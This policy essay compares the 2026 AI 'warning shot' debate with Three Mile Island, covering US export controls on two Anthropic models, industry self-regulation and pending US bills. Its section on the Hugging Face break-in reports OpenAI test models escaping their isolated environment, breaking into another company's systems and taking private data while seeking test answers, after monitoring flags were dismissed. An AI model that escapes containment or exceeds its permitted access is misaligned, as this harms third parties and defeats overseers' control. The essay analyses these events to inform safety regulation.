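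### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government stopped two leading AI models in a single evening. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against being used for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

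The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, though its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier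 model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It also warns that businesses that had built the models into their software might face interruptions.

Anthropic complied but objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. If so, the order improved safety very little, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

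Over the next two weeks the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Fables return and fallout* quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited "significant progress" in the talks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, faster warnings about failed safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It was also drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious such failures are. Kahn and Forlini say the government lifted the controls because of the stronger safeguards and the agreement to work on that scale.

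This episode supports one part of the overreaction argument, that a government can halt an AI model suddenly and with little explanation. It doesn't support the rest of the argument, because officials acted on a technical report, when no accident had hurt anyone and there had been no public panic. The halt also lasted only 18 days, largely because Anthropic could change its product in that time. No utility could have changed a half-built reactor that quickly.

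The less visible effects may last longer. An executive order of 2 June invited companies to let the government test their models before release, and stated that it did not create any "mandatory government licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Yet when the controls ended, Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. According to Kahn and Forlini, OpenAI also said the government had asked it to delay GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released widely on 9 July after talks about safeguards. The government denies that it is running a licensing system in practice. Such informal approvals could slow the release of new models without any new law. In September, Trump and Congress were still in no hurry to pass one, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call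 for AI regulation* (2026).

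## The hope that a limited accident brings needed rules

People who hope for a warning shot are also predicting a chain of events. First, an AI system does harm that everyone can see but society can recover from. The public then blames the technology or its makers, and stays interested long enough for politicians to feel they must act. Somebody already has workable proposals and allies to push them, and the resulting rules make a much larger disaster less likely.

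Hardly anyone who argues that a limited AI accident would bring needed rules wants the accident to happen. They expect governments to do little without one, because arguments about a disaster nobody has seen rarely move voters. Kahn and Forlini report that some AI security experts thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to create enough public pressure. The 1979 accident did lead to public pressure and new rules, although its effect on safety is harder to measure.

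### What changed after the meltdown

Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. At the end of October, the commission concluded that, without human error, the equipment would have kept the accident minor, but it put much of the blame on the organisations that had prepared the operators poorly. The NRC had concentrated on sudden breaks in large pipes and neglected small leaks. After the 1977 leak at Davis-Besse, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made the reactors at both plants, had urged the company to warn operators against shutting off the emergency pumps too soon, but it never sent the warning.

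The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter kept the five and gave the chairman more power. Most members favoured some kind of pause in construction permits, but they could not agree on its terms and did not recommend one.

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980, and that May it published an action plan. Utilities had to improve their control rooms, install better instruments and give operators more practice on simulators. New emergency procedures let operators respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before they knew what was broken. The agency stationed inspectors at every plant and required emergency plans for the area within about ten miles. It could move quickly on the emergency plans because a government task force had proposed the ten-mile zone in December 1978, three months before the accident. Existing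 law allowed the NRC to impose these changes, but no American agency had comparable authority over the safety of AI models in 2026.

In December 1979, the utilities set up their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, watch a plant's staff at work and grade the plant. The public never learns the grades, but the chief executives hear them in front of one another at a private meeting. INPO cannot fine anyone, but a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

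In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that proud and independent companies put up with this because they believed another accident at any plant could ruin them all.

INPO arguably did more for safety than the NRC's reforms. INPO's staff knew how to run reactors, while internal NRC reports described missed inspections and inspectors who did not know enough to see what needed changing. But INPO also depended on the NRC. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's complaints helped to force out the utility's leaders only after that shutdown.

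Plants seem to have become safer. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s many had none. Over roughly the same period, reactors' output rose from under 60 percent of their maximum to about 90 percent, which would be difficult if equipment kept failing. These are indirect measures of safety, and other changes helped, including the sale of many plants to companies that specialised in running them.

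Meltdowns are too rare to settle the matter. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, and have run for more than 4,500 since without another meltdown. At a rate of one per 500 reactor-years, there would have been about nine more. But a rate calculated from a single accident could easily be five times too high, and if it was, the chance of no further meltdowns was still about one in six.

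There has also been at least one very close call, in 2002, when workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had allowed the plant to postpone the inspection that revealed the damage, and INPO had not caught it either. The reforms reduced the risk, probably by a good deal, but both organisations still missed warnings.

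### Why this accident got a response

Other American reactors had failed before Three Mile Island without much public reaction. An Army reactor in Idaho exploded in 1961, killing three men, and part of the core melted at the Fermi 1 plant near Detroit in 1966. The amount of harm therefore cannot explain why Three Mile Island mattered so much more. In 1979, a film about a meltdown was in cinemas, the utility repeatedly had to correct its statements, and the antinuclear movement already had allies among environmentalists and opponents of nuclear weapons. Public support for nuclear power was similar in France, but the antinuclear movement there had no such coalition or political party behind it and failed to stop new plants.

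The practical lesson for people who want AI rules is to have proposals and allies ready before an accident. The ten-mile zone shows how much this preparation can matter. Some advocates would also encourage realistic films or television about AI disasters, hoping for another *China Syndrome*. That plan seems much less reliable, because frightened voters can make a government act without making it act sensibly. A coalition that leans towards one party may also turn the other party against AI regulation altogether.

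### The pandemic objection

Covid-19 is a counterexample, since it killed millions of people and governments did little afterwards to prepare for the next pandemic. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* attributes this objection to the writer David Chapman, among others, and answers it by pointing to Three Mile Island, where the public had an industry to blame. It predicts that the response to an AI catastrophe will resemble the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, with new agencies, larger intelligence budgets and some bad mistakes.

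That reply is persuasive for a disaster that kills millions, which is mainly what the author has in mind. One commenter agreed that a large AI disaster would bring strong rules but doubted that a small one would, and small ones seem more likely to come first. Three Mile Island counts against this doubt, because it killed nobody and still led to new rules. Another commenter imagined experts disputing the cause of a disaster for a year, by which time the public has lost interest. This problem is more serious for AI than for reactors, because a melted core is in a known building with a known owner.

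Other doubts concern the quality of the rules. Congress might accidentally ban promising safety work, or turn safety into paperwork that researchers complete without thinking. One commenter expected a warning shot to be enough only for a society already close to handling AI well. Three Mile Island partly supports that view, because before the 1979 accident the United States already had a nuclear regulator, a body of nuclear law and an emergency-planning proposal waiting for approval.

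Others want the safeguards in place before an accident happens. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued that developers should have to show that their systems are acceptably safe before release, as nuclear operators do. In The Guardian in 2026, he asked whether it would take a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" to bring regulation. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and called for layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

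Nuclear engineers know more than AI companies about backups and learning from small failures. Their experience is a less complete guide to containing AI, because some AI models have started to do something very like looking for gaps in their containment, which a reactor does not do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of the software platform Hugging Face. The models were looking for answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

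This is close to what advocates of the warning-shot argument had described. The harm was real but small, and nobody disputed for long who had caused it. Peter Wallich, a former official at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that it was "a clear warning shot". In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". Five weeks later, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) also used the term "warning shot".

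OpenAI had missed earlier signs. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. As with the unsent warning at Babcock & Wilcox, somebody inside the organisation had seen part of the problem, but the information did not lead the people in charge to act in time.

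The company then locked away the model chiefly responsible and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. By late August it was resuming some work, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Around the start of October, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, Astra, after it failed the company's safety tests. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea.

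These pauses were costly, but far less severe than the end of reactor orders. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available by December. The main federal measures also left companies free to keep investing in data centres and chips.

### Public opinion

Americans were hostile to parts of the AI industry by the autumn, but much of that hostility began before July. Fortune (2026) reports that three polling series showed opinion turning against data centres in February and March. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. In two other polls, at least 71 percent opposed having a data centre nearby, more than opposed having a nuclear plant nearby.

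Electricity bills explain some of this, since 77 percent of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about rising rates. A survey for the news site Transformer asked more directly about AI and found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. But a single poll taken after the break-in cannot show what effect the break-in had.

### An INPO for AI?

US officials were considering an industry watchdog before OpenAI announced what its models had done. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) appeared on 20 July, the day before the announcement. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed something similar for AI, with voluntary participation until the safety tests proved reliable.

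In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's reported name and notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

INPO shows that an industry self-regulator can improve safety, but it had advantages that an AI version would lack. Most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing one another how to train operators. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. A utility that ignored INPO also risked trouble with a regulator that could close its plant, and stockbrokers similarly answer to the government as well as to FINRA. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation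 Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulators have a limited use but can't replace public oversight. The experience of Peach Bottom also suggests that self-regulation needs public oversight.

### The response in Washington

The White House chose to work mainly through agreements with the companies. On 29 September it announced an executive order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised cooperation over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

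The accord contained no dates until December. Six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, then agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Outside inspection is still worth borrowing from nuclear power. It will matter much more if the auditors can see models that companies use only internally, since one of those caused most of the damage in July.

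Some bills followed in Congress within days. The Framework (2026), a policy podcast, lists the AI Kill Switch Act among several safety bills with sponsors from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. They could act that quickly because they took the bill's core from a 269-page draft that had been circulating for weeks, much as the NRC had its ten-mile zone ready before the Three Mile Island accident.

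In a September letter citing the summer's AI incidents, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and many other groups in asking the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. But the full House had still not taken up any of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

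Companies also tried to shape the law. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a leaked draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous releases harder to stop.

By 4 December there were three major proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

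| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, tests before internal use, and liability for harm to third parties |

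The SAFE AI Act fits the July incident best. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a requirement for approval before release would not have covered it on its own. Wallich had criticized existing AI rules for the same reason, since most of them do not apply to models that companies use internally.

It is hard to know how much of this activity the break-in caused. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the July incident might not bring regulation by itself, but that it came soon after Mythos had alarmed officials. The break-in seems to have added urgency to proposals that were already moving and given their supporters a real example to cite.

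Putting a law into effect may take longer than passing it. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt models, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up INPO within nine months, and the NRC published its action plan within fourteen.
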